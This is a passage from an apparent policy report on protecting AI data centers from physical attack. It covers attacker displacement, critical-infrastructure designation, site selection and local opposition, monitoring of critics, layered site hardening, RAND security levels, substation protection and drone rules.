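The formula also assumes that attackers do not react to the defense. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler tested that assumption in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model in which a change in one kind of attack could affect the others. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports elsewhere followed. Hijackings fell, but assassinations rose, as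 did other kinds of hostage-taking. Fortifying American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings but increased assassinations of officials outside them.

Attackers deterred from one target do not always switch to another. In a 2009 review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, Guerette and Bowers found displacement in about a quarter of their observations. About as often, crime also fell in neighboring places or other categories. Someone with a grievance against one company may also have no other target they want to attack. Operators should therefore expect some displacement without assuming that protection is useless.

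Even partial substitution affects how a company should divide its budget. Suppose it owns two campuses, A and B, each with the same risk as Alder Ridge before the improvement. Their combined expected loss is $11.2 million a year. For the same money, the company can raise A's defense from 30 to 70 percent or raise both campuses' defenses to 50 percent.

| Expected yearly loss | No attackers move | Half of A's attackers move to B | All of A's attackers move to B |
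|---|---|---|---|
| All the money on A | $8.0 million | $9.6 million | $11.2 million |
| Money split equally | $8.0 million | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |

If a company spends its whole security budget on site A and all the attackers notice, they will attack site B instead and the company will have gained nothing. Splitting the money between two equally valuable sites gives attackers no reason to switch. If A is worth more than B, it deserves more protection, up to the point where B becomes the more attractive target. The same reasoning applies within a site and between buildings and people, since a well-guarded campus may leave an executive's home as the easier target.

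Some measures do not push attackers elsewhere. In a 1998 study of hidden tracking devices in cars, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that thefts fell across whole cities because thieves could not tell which cars had one. The owners who paid for the devices received less than a tenth of the benefit. Better police work and spare capacity that any of a company's campuses can use also help more than one site, whereas a higher fence at one campus may send attackers to another.

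### Costs that the operator does not count

If B belongs to a competitor, A's owner has an incentive to divert attackers there. If all the attackers move, A's owner saves $5.6 million a year and the competitor's expected loss rises by the same amount. A's owner would still save money by paying $5 million a year for a measure that doesn't reduce the total expected loss.

Other losses fall on people who don't own the data center. Customers lose income or services, and cloud contracts usually limit their compensation to a credit on the bill. Neighbors may breathe smoke or lose electricity, and the town pays for the firefighters and police. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Congress that an internal fault in one Amazon cloud region in October 2025 disrupted phone companies, an airline, payment apps and banks.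 The outage lasted less than a day and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars.

An operator that considers only its own losses will spend too little on protection when an attack would also harm others. If a successful attack on Alder Ridge cost the owner $400 million and outsiders $600 million, the better defense would be worth 0.02 × 0.4 × $1 billion, or $8 million a year, to everyone combined. It would be worth only $3.2 million a year to the owner, who would turn it down at $5 million. Regulation, subsidies or a duty to compensate customers could close the gap.

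### The argument over critical infrastructure status

These outside costs are one reason some governments give data centers a special status. Britain designated them as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The government promised a team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to its security agencies, and coordination with the emergency services during an incident. The designation did not itself set security rules. TechRadar's *The UK data center Critical National Infrastructure* predicted that these would come from a separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which, as its name suggests, deals more with cyberattacks than with physical attacks.

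American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government recognizes 16 sectors and gives each a lead agency. Data centers have no sector of their own and fall partly under communications and partly under information technology. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a proposed framework from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asks four things of a new sector:

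1. Its assets provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Disrupting it would have debilitating effects.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not manage its risks adequately.
4. It would benefit from the coordination that the status brings.

At a House subcommittee hearing on 29 April 2026, chairman Andy Ogles complained that current arrangements do not make clear which agency should lead the response to an attack on a data center. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that Robert Mayer of the telecom association USTelecom saw a benefit in a separate coordinating council, and that Montgomery suggested one sector for data centers and cloud companies. Montgomery's written testimony asked only that CISA explain where data centers fit.

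MeriTalk writes that all the witnesses agreed that Congress should mirror Britain's designations, but the hearing was less unanimous by CyberScoop's account. Scott Algeier, who runs an information-sharing group for technology companies, took no position on a separate sector. He also said that data centers were already part of the discussions, which bears directly on whether existing institutions are adequate.

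Calls to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector grew over the summer. In June the American Security Project called for AI data centers to become the 17th sector. In August Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a much broader sector that would also include AI models, chip factories and the platforms that deliver AI to users. There were still 16 sectors that month, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

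In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security launched ANCHOR-CI, which again lets companies and officials talk in confidence. It replaces a council that gave such meetings legal protection until the department abolished it in March 2025. After that, the oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026). CyberScoop describes four types of council under CISA's management, including councils for emerging threats and councils for regions. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, said ANCHOR-CI also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, which weakens the case for creating a new sector.

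Supporters of a new sector want one agency to be responsible before an attack happens. Designation can also bring free help, such as threat intelligence and incident response, and would give CISA reason to spend more of its limited time on data centers. The American Security Project says no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center, but designation would not create such a rule by itself. Both organizations also ask for federal security baselines, which would do more to make reluctant operators spend money on security.

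The main objection is that the label achieves little without people to act on it. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, reports that CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce under Trump and cut back its help to operators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Washington often names something critical "without building the machinery needed to protect it." Krell works in an industry that would profit from more spending on security, but the communications sector supports his point. It has had the label for years, yet Montgomery found that its latest public plan dates from 2015. GAO asked CISA in 2021 to assess whether its support for the sector worked, and CISA had not done so by the time of the hearing.

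Another objection is that the category is already too broad. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that officials can classify almost anything as critical infrastructure and that the framework is unfit for regulating AI. Space and cloud companies have sought the same status. Hayden expects agencies to fight over which of them leads on AI.

CISA is moving away from defining critical infrastructure by whole sectors. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* quotes its acting director, Nick Andersen, who wants to focus on the systems whose loss would do the most harm. He regards AI as a capability and the data centers behind it as "probably critical." His approach suits data centers better than giving them all one label. A huge campus that only trains models could burn down at enormous cost to its owner but with little immediate harm to the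 public, while a much smaller building might keep several hospitals running.

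## Choosing sites and dealing with neighbors

A security manager can add guards, cameras and stronger doors to a finished data center, but can't move it farther from a border or closer to a fire station. The site also determines who the neighbors are. In 2026 neighbors blocked or delayed more than a hundred American projects, mostly through hearings, petitions and votes.

### Five security criteria

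Companies usually choose sites for cheap power, available land and a low risk of floods. Protecting a site from deliberate attack adds five more criteria, and each conflicts with something else the company or its neighbors want.

| Criterion | What to look for | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| War risk | A country that is unlikely to be attacked and has good air defenses | Generous offers from governments in more dangerous regions |
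| Separate power feeds | Two grid lines that arrive by different routes from different substations | Landowners along the second route |
| Emergency response time | Police and fire crews close enough to arrive in time | Distance from homes |
| Distance from homes | Few people within reach of smoke, noise or a stray missile | Fast help, and neighbors who might notice a stranger |
| Room for a buffer | Empty land around the buildings, so that an alarm can sound early | The price of land and the loss of farms |

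The hardest conflict to avoid is between a remote site and a fast police response. At Alder Ridge, the fictional campus described earlier, intruders need 15 minutes to get from the fence to the equipment and damage it. Police would reach the campus in 10 minutes if it were at the edge of a town, but on remote ranch land they would need 35 minutes and arrive 20 minutes too late, even if an alarm went off at the fence. The remote campus would need its own response force or much stronger barriers, and the owner should add their cost to the price of the land.

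A buffer restores some of that time. It also helps the neighbors, because noise from a compact source falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles. But buffers use a lot of land. If OpenAI's 875-acre campus in Abilene were a square, adding a 500-meter buffer on every side would bring it to about 2,050 acres.

Companies that build data centers near one another can share warnings, and local fire crews learn how to deal with their buildings, but one failure can affect many sites. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more than 250 data centers, according to WTOP News' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). In July 2024 a fault on Northern Virginia's grid caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power at once. That did no lasting harm, but a company with its main and reserve campuses in the same cluster could lose both in a longer outage.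 Governments sometimes encourage clusters for other reasons. Germany, citing grid congestion, has restricted new data centers of more than 70 megawatts to two locations, according to The Soufan Center.

A company that adds up scores for the five criteria may choose a site with a fatal weakness, such as being in range of an enemy's missiles, because the land is cheap. It is safer to set a minimum for each criterion, reject every site that falls short and only then compare costs. This matters more as permits become harder to get in the United States, because a company tired of local opposition may be tempted to build in a country where approval is quick but the risk of war is higher.

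### How strong the opposition is

Seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data center in their area, and 48 percent strongly oppose it, according to a Gallup poll (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). An exit poll in November found that 76 percent of voters opposed having one in their community. These figures don't measure support for violence.

The opposition is also organized. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports 833 groups in 49 states, as counted by Data Center Watch, a project that sells research on the political risks of building. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year, roughly as much as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported a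 quieter second quarter, with 45 projects worth $68 billion. Both totals include projects that were only delayed, so they overstate how much investment was permanently lost.

On 14 July New York became the first state to impose a data center moratorium. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) says Governor Kathy Hochul's order halts new projects of more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. In September Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data center permits. Oregon's governor made a similar request, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes as a de facto moratorium.

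The elections of 3 November added to the pressure. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters in ten states sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta project. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. In the exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but the question covered both together, so we can't tell how much data centers mattered alone.

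Later that month, Loudoun County's supervisors voted to delay approvals for data centers and electrical substations for a year (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). Loudoun has long experience of data centers and gets a large share of its tax revenue from them, but this has not been enough to keep local support. Amazon had already given up a contested site there in October (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). The pause could affect security if an existing campus needs a new substation for its second power feed. In New York, a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Governor Hochul in early December but was not yet law (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

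Local moratoria on data centers have so far slowed construction very little. Local governments passed 173 of them in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). But when the research firm SemiAnalysis checked the projects in areas with moratoria one by one, it found that only about 2.3 of 21 gigawatts were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Many moratoria cover places where nobody has asked to build. Harpersville, Alabama, for example, adopted one after developers approached neighboring towns (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

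The SemiAnalysis figure leaves out the Texas halt, which could matter much more. The firm's *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) calls a long halt in Texas the biggest single risk to American data center construction. By November, about three quarters of the capacity due in 20 leading states in 2027 was under construction, but work had not begun on most of the 62 gigawatts that the firm expects nationwide in 2028.

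### What the neighbors object to

The share of Americans who think data centers are mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30 to 49 percent between January and August 2026, according to *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy 2026). The share who think they are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 to 54 percent, and for home energy costs from 38 to 50 percent. Only 4 percent saw a mostly good effect in any of these areas. On local jobs, 24 percent thought data centers were mostly bad.

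The complaint about bills is partly about who pays for the grid. A utility that builds lines for a new campus may recover the cost from all its customers. If it spends $600 million and has a million customers, each pays $30 a year for 20 years, before interest. If the campus closes after five years, the customers still owe most of the money. Electricity costs have risen 42 percent since 2019, according to a Brookings Institution report cited in the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026). Data centers are only one cause of that rise, but residents notice them more than fuel prices or old power lines. Tax breaks add to the resentment. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion.

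Some water complaints are about construction rather than cooling. The Georgia residents whose story spread widely in May blamed the construction of Meta's data center for contaminating their water, so a promise to use less water once it opened would not have addressed their complaint. Noise matters most to people close to the fans and generators. The Soufan Center found fewer posts about noise than about water or power, probably because few people live near enough to hear it. A company that judges local feeling from social media may therefore overlook complaints from its nearest neighbors.

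Land disputes can be the hardest to settle with money. A farming family in Kentucky turned down $26 million for part of its farm. In Georgia, a family faces the forced sale of its home for a power line that will carry 70 to 80 percent of its electricity to data centers. Secrecy makes other complaints worse, especially when residents learn that their officials signed confidentiality agreements before the public knew about the project.

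### What a company can offer

Disclosing a project early does a company less harm than disclosing it late. Before applying for a permit, the company can publish the campus's expected power and water use, the noise expected at the nearest home, how often it will test the generators, and who will own the site. This may raise the price of land and give opponents more time to organize, but they will find out anyway, since nobody can hide a large campus. The company can still keep its floor plans and guard schedules private.

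A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises, for example, money for schools, local jobs or limits on noise in return for support. It binds the developer only if it sets deadlines and penalties and gives somebody the right to enforce them in court. It should also bind later owners and tenants, because the company that builds a campus may not run it.

A company can directly address the complaint about electricity bills by paying for the lines and substations it needs. It also guarantees a minimum payment for a fixed number of years, so that other customers don't have to cover the debt if it leaves. Florida now requires large data centers to pay the full cost of their power, and Hochul's plans for New York include making developers contribute to grid upgrades.

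Independent monitoring lets residents check whether the company is keeping its other promises. An outside engineer measures noise and water use and publishes the results. The company pays for the work, but it should not be able to choose or dismiss the engineer on its own.

### One agreement that held and one that failed

No agreement over an AI campus is old enough to show whether it will last, but other large projects have longer histories. In the early 1970s oil companies wanted to build a terminal at Sullom Voe in Shetland, a group of Scottish islands. In 1974, before the companies built anything, Parliament gave the islands' elected council special legal powers over the development, which the council used to negotiate payments for the disturbance. The companies paid about £81 million by 2000, and a charitable trust spent it on the islanders.

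The developer of the Atlantic Yards project in Brooklyn signed a benefit agreement with eight local groups in 2005. Some of the groups received money from the developer, and many residents who opposed the project had no part in the talks. The agreement called for an independent monitor, but the developer never hired one, so residents had to find out for themselves which promises it had kept. The basketball arena opened in 2012, but much of the promised affordable housing came years late.

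A legal settlement can let construction go ahead without residents' consent. In Saline Township, Michigan, the township board voted against rezoning farmland for a 1.4-gigawatt campus that is part of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate project. The developer sued, and the board settled. Construction went ahead, but residents blamed the board and tried to recall its members, and the treasurer resigned over death threats.

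### Whether consent reduces violence

Local consent could reduce delay, violence or both. The evidence is much better on delay.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition delays projects | Canceled projects, permit halts and counts by Data Center Watch | Strong |
| A fair agreement reduces delay | A few cases, perhaps in places where opposition was already weak | Weak |
| Consent makes residents less likely to turn violent | Comparisons of countries, such as Rucht's work on anti-nuclear movements | Weak |
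| Consent deters attackers from elsewhere | None in favor, and several attacks that point the other way | Very weak |

Local consent does little to stop attackers with wider political grievances. In May 1981 the Irish Republican Army set off a bomb at the Sullom Voe oil terminal on the day the Queen came to open it. Nobody was hurt. The bombers' quarrel was with the British state, so the islanders' good terms with the oil companies were no protection. The anarchist cells that attacked sites in Berlin and Meudon objected to surveillance, war and the power demands of AI, so quieter fans or a new school would not have satisfied them.

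A data center can win official approval and still face violent anger. Someone shot at the home of Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson after he voted for a data center in his district.

Researchers are unlikely to learn soon whether agreements with neighbors reduce attacks, because attacks are so rare. Suppose sites without an agreement suffer one attempt every 50 years and an agreement halves that rate. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 2,300 site-years in each group, for example by following 230 sites with agreements and 230 without for ten years. Epoch AI follows only 99 AI data centers.

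Companies therefore have good reasons to seek their neighbors' consent, including fairness and fewer delays, but they should not cut their security budget because they have it. Good relations may still help security, since a neighbor who trusts the company is more likely to call when something looks wrong.

### Watching the critics

American police and intelligence agencies have started to treat violence against technology as a separate threat. WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports on "anti-technology extremists" from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. IBTimes UK's *Secret Docs Reveal Trump Admin Zeroes in on Data Centers* quotes WIRED's description of the category as "worryingly broad." The FBI replied that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other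 federal crimes.

One of these bulletins is public. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes an alert sent in December 2025 by a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department. The center warned that violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking data centers, but acknowledged that it had no specific information about plans to attack any in the area. The alert's examples included a post about burning down data centers, a Facebook meme and references to a fictional revolt against machines in the novel *Dune*. Its indicators of risk included "disruptive First Amendment activity," meaning protest and speech that the US Constitution may protect.

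Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, reported in September that Anthropic was building such a system and listed activism as a "global threat." That description could fit anything from alerts about a protest outside an office, which are ordinary security work, to files on named critics, which would be hard to defend if the critics were acting lawfully. Judging the system fairly requires Anthropic's own account of what the system collects, how long the company keeps the data and whether it passes names to the police.

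The security case for monitoring is that some attackers reveal themselves in public. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had written about killing technology executives months earlier, and someone might have stopped him if they had recognized the danger. Police also need to know when a large protest will take place, at least to keep traffic moving and separate opposing groups.

The civil liberties case against screening data center critics for threats starts with how few of them are dangerous. If seven in ten American adults oppose a local data center, that is about 180 million people. Suppose one in a million of them is planning violence, and a screening system catches 90 percent of those 180 people while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 162 dangerous people and about 1.8 million harmless ones, or some 11,000 false alarms for each real threat. Police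 could not investigate them all, and many people would learn that they were on a list because they had complained about their water bill. In a similar case, Pennsylvania's governor apologized in 2010 after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of gas drilling.

Some critics go further and argue that broad labels create extremists. If police place a speech at a hearing on the same scale as a plan for arson, moderate people may stop taking part, and angrier ones may decide that lawful protest is useless. Arrests at public meetings could have the same effect, and *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes such arrests in several disputes. The argument is plausible, and Lubrano also warns that repressing genuine concerns can increase extremism. But in the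 British campaign against animal rights extremists, police used a very broad label and violence still fell steeply. That campaign succeeded mainly through arrests for specific crimes, which police could have made without the label.

Broad monitoring may also deprive the police of their best source of warnings. The investigation into the June plot against an event at the White House began when the mother of a 19-year-old suspect called the police about his weapons and the online group he had joined. Relatives and fellow activists are more likely to call if they trust the police to tell a dangerous person from one who is only angry. Agencies and companies can protect that trust by opening a file only when someone threatens or prepares violence, deleting it if the concern proves unfounded, and letting an outside body check that they follow these rules.

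### Claims of foreign influence

President Trump has described American opposition to data centers as a "China PR thing." Experts told the fact-checking site PolitiFact in September that this was exaggerated, according to a headline in Data Center Watch's briefing. Their assessment doesn't rule out some foreign activity, and a government competing with the United States in AI has an obvious motive to encourage delay.

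Finding foreign accounts that post against data centers would show only that somebody was trying to influence the debate. To show that the accounts drive the opposition, researchers would need evidence that real residents changed their views or actions because of the posts. Counts of posts or shares can't establish that, especially if many of the accounts sharing the posts are also fake.

Much of the evidence points to domestic causes of the opposition. Pew surveyed 10,548 American adults, and only Ohio voters can take part in an Ohio referendum. One of the year's largest bursts of online anger followed a video that an American newsroom, More Perfect Union, filmed with Georgia residents and a member of Congress. The complaint came from the residents, though foreign accounts may have spread the video further.

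Companies and officials should report fake accounts to the platforms and, if they suspect a foreign government, to the FBI. They should not dismiss the people at a public hearing because such accounts exist. A resident whose well has turned brown still needs the water tested, even if fake accounts are also posting about it.

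## Hardening the site and its power supply

A site's defenses form layers, from the surrounding land to the server rooms. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), Britain's agency for physical security, recommends arranging them differently for different attackers. Against people who use force, NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* advises detecting them as early as possible and then slowing them down. Against spies, who want to go unnoticed, it advises concentrating barriers, access checks and sensors close to the equipment. An AI campus needs both arrangements, but the outer layers do more against sabotage.

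### From the boundary to the server hall

The costs in this table are rough illustrations for a new campus the size of OpenAI's in Abilene.

| Layer | What it stops | What it doesn't stop | Rough cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | People approaching unseen; part of the force of an explosion | Drones, missiles, insiders | $12 million for 1,175 acres at $10,000 an acre | Sheds, parked cars and tall plants appear near the fence |
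| Vehicle barriers | Cars and trucks | People on foot | About $10,000 per fixed post | Staff leave a gate open for deliveries |
| Fence and sensors | Casual trespassers | Determined intruders, for more than a minute or so | $7.5 million for 7.5 km at $1,000 a meter | Guards ignore alarms because most are false |
| Entry control | Strangers, and people with a borrowed pass | Authorized people who mean harm | $350,000 a year per guard post at $40 an hour | More people are inside than the entry log lists |
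| Separated halls | Damage spreading from one hall to the next | Loss of any power or cooling the halls share | Duplicate equipment, which is cheapest to plan before construction | One fault stops two halls |
| Fire compartments | Fire and smoke, for a limited time | Water damage | Small in a new building, large in a working one | Propped-open fire doors, unsealed cable holes |
| Protected cooling and generators | Tampering and flying debris | A direct hit from a military weapon | Moderate for walls, high for a second set of machines | Machines start in tests but fail under full load |

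The outer layers are cheap compared with what they protect. The fence would cost about 0.02 percent of the $31.2 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the Abilene campus. Guards cost more over time, since staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year.

Test engineers rate a vehicle barrier by the weight and speed of the truck it can stop. Speed matters more than weight, because a truck at 50 miles per hour carries 2.8 times the energy of the same truck at 30. Bends in the approach road slow a truck, so they can help as much as a stronger barrier. A fence delays intruders only briefly, so its main use is to carry the first alarm.

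An entry vestibule (a small space between two interlocking doors) admits one person at a time, so nobody can follow an employee in. NPSA recommends grilles on any duct large enough for a person to fit through, and locks and alarms on the covers of cable chambers.

Separating buildings and equipment can limit the damage from a fire. In March 2021 a fire destroyed one of four data centers on the Strasbourg campus of the French cloud company OVHcloud and damaged another, according to *Data centre security*, by NPSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025) puts the number of websites taken down at about 3.6 million. An equipment failure caused the fire, but arson could spread in the same way. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon took 647 public systems offline. Batteries belong in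 a separate room behind a fire wall, and drains and raised equipment can limit the kind of water damage that Amazon suffered in the Gulf.

Cooling needs special care because densely packed AI servers overheat and shut down within minutes of losing it. Most sites have spare chillers, but these are meant to cover machines that break down one at a time. Suppose a hall needs ten chillers and has twelve, in two groups of six. It can lose any two, but an attack that destroys one group leaves only 60 percent of the cooling it needs. To keep full cooling after losing a group, the hall would need two groups of ten in different places. NPSA also advises operators to run the computers that control cooling and ventilation from a secure room, away from reception and guest areas.

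### What the building standards cover

TIA-942, the best-known American standard for data centers, comes from the Telecommunications Industry Association and rates sites from 1 to 4. A site rated 1 has basic power and cooling, and one rated 2 adds spare components. At a site rated 3, staff can service any part of the power and cooling without stopping the servers. A site rated 4 keeps running after any single fault. The standard also covers location, fire safety and physical security.

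The European EN 50600 series of standards classifies protection and availability separately, with four classes for each. Designers assign a protection class to each area of a building, so a reception desk might be in class 1 and a server hall in class 3 or 4. This suits a layered defense better than a single grade for the whole site.

A buyer can't use either system to judge whether a site would withstand sabotage, because an attacker can cause several faults at once and even a site rated 4 is only meant to survive one. The think tank IAPS consulted 21 hardware and cybersecurity experts for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which found no security standard written specifically for AI data centers. It proposed starting with a baseline of current best practice and adding stricter levels later.

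The British guidance consists mainly of questions an owner should be able to answer, such as whether the communications cables enter by physically separate routes, whether an attacker could reach the battery and generator rooms, and whether there are enough guards and engineers to keep up a response for days. Data Center Dynamics' *UK's NCSC and CPNI offer data center security guidance* predicted that experienced operators would find the advice too general to be much use. That may be right for engineers, but tenants, insurers and planning officials can put the same questions to an operator. The guidance, which predates the strikes of 2026, also calls disruptive attacks less likely than attacks on data.

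### RAND's five levels

AI companies more often discuss security using five levels from the American research organization RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines each level by the attacker it should stop and lists measures that experts considered the minimum.

| Level | Attacker | Main physical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The ordinary protection of a cloud provider's data center |
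| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Guards, entry for authorized people only, a visitor log |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, insiders | Guards or locks at all times, searches for intruders and hidden devices, tests of physical access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | More guards, a record of all access, mock intrusions |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Still more guards, supervision of everyone inside, protection for executives |

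Each level includes the measures below it. The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to eight at SL5.

RAND designed these levels to prevent theft, and its report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of model weights, not the availability of the model. The guards, locks and mock intrusions also hinder a saboteur. But the physical measures control access to the weights, so a company could meet all of them with its chillers and substation behind an ordinary fence.

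At SL5, the top security level, protection against theft can make recovery harder. SL5 puts security well ahead of availability, so it bars staff from connecting an outside device to an isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. It also rules out any backup method of recovering encryption keys. If the only keys burned with the building, encrypted copies of the model elsewhere would be useless. A company that adopts SL5 therefore needs to decide where a second set of keys could survive, or accept that it could lose the model in one fire.

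In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that companies can use proven technology to build SL5 sites that only run finished models. Users would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) accepts similar limits, including intermittent service and very few people on site. A smaller staff reduces the number of possible insiders but leaves fewer people to notice smoke or repair a pump. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level approach to research know-how, so it has less to do with protecting buildings.

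A draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of engineers and security specialists, comes closest to covering sabotage. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) list availability among their goals and say the construction rules should depend on whether the owner also fears sabotage. They borrow from US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings and no windows.

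Those rules allow guards five minutes to respond to an alarm if secret material is lying open and 15 if it is locked in approved containers. A server hall needs the shorter time because running servers can't be locked in containers. At the fictional Alder Ridge campus, intruders would also need only 12 minutes to get from the outer door to the equipment and damage it. Thiergart and colleagues do not settle how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression of different secure areas, which is a central question for preventing destruction.

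### Power outside the fence

A campus also depends on substations and power lines that its guards don't patrol. On 16 April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 large transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. The police arrived just after the shooting stopped, saw nothing wrong through a locked gate and left, and nobody has been charged. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, avoided a major blackout by routing power around the substation. Repairs took 27 days and cost more than $15 million.

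The utility promised to spend about $100 million on substation security over three years. In March 2014 federal regulators ordered a mandatory physical security standard for the grid, and in November they approved one, known as CIP-014. It works in steps:

1. The owner of large transmission substations works out which of them could, if lost, cause instability or a spreading blackout on the wider grid.
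2. An independent reviewer checks that list.
3. The owner assesses the threats to each listed substation and to the control center that operates it.
4. The owner writes and carries out a security plan, with a timetable.
5. An independent reviewer checks the assessment and the plan.

CIP-014 doesn't prescribe particular walls or cameras, so owners can adapt their security plans to each site. Its biggest limitation for data centers is that it protects the grid, not individual customers. Losing a substation that feeds a single campus may black out the campus without endangering the wider grid, in which case the standard won't apply.

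In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for days. CIP-014 did not cover either site. Regulators asked for a review, and in 2023 NERC, which writes the grid standards, advised against extending CIP-014 to more substations. Protecting thousands of small substations would cost customers a great deal, and losing one would usually cause only a local outage. A data center owner should therefore ask its utility whether the standard covers the substations it relies on and, if not, offer to pay for better protection. Some data center companies are building their own substations, according to Bloomberg Government.

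Spare transformers do the most to shorten a long outage. A new large unit takes about two and a half years to arrive, while a crew can install a stored one in weeks. If the computers at Abilene cost $21 billion and last five years, each idle day wastes about $11.5 million. If six transformers share the load, losing one wastes $1.9 million a day, so a $10 million spare would pay for itself in less than a week. American utilities also share stocks of spares. A campus can join such a scheme only if its transformers match the stored ones, so it helps to choose a common voltage and design from the start.

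A second power feed helps only if it is separate from the first. Suppose each of two feeds fails for ten hours a year at random times. Both would be down together for about 41 seconds a year on average. But if both come from one substation that fails for an hour every ten years, the substation's failures add an average of six minutes a year, almost nine times as much. Each feed must also be able to carry the whole load alone.

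A site that generates its own power depends on fuel instead of the grid. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so running all 1,200 megawatts at Abilene would take about 7 million liters a day, or about 240 tanker trucks. Diesel makes sense for safety systems, cooling and the most important servers, while the rest shut down in an orderly way. A gas plant can run for as long as its pipeline works, though large turbines can take up to four years to arrive. A campus with both gas and grid power is safer than one with either alone, provided that no single attack or fault can disable both.

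### Drones over the site

Operators can detect drones with radar, radio receivers, cameras and microphones. Radio receivers can often locate the pilot of a small drone, so police can question them. Radar detects more types of drone, but birds may cause false alarms. Neither gives much warning. A military drone flying at 50 meters per second covers the last two kilometers in 40 seconds, which is enough time for staff near windows to take cover but not to get help.

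In 2020 four US federal agencies warned private buyers that using some drone detectors might break surveillance laws by intercepting radio signals.

It is usually illegal for a private company to disable a drone. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a federal crime, and a separate law bans jamming its signals. Congress has made exceptions for the departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security at certain sites and events. In December 2025 it extended the power to state and local police and prison officers who have completed federal training. A data center's own guards still lack this power, but they can record the drone, move people indoors and call the police.

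European Union rules govern how people fly drones, but each member country decides who may stop one, generally the police, the armed forces and a few other public bodies. Britain takes a similar approach, and European radio laws generally ban private jamming. Ukraine is an exception because of the war, and since late 2025 it has let companies that run critical infrastructure form air defense groups under military command.

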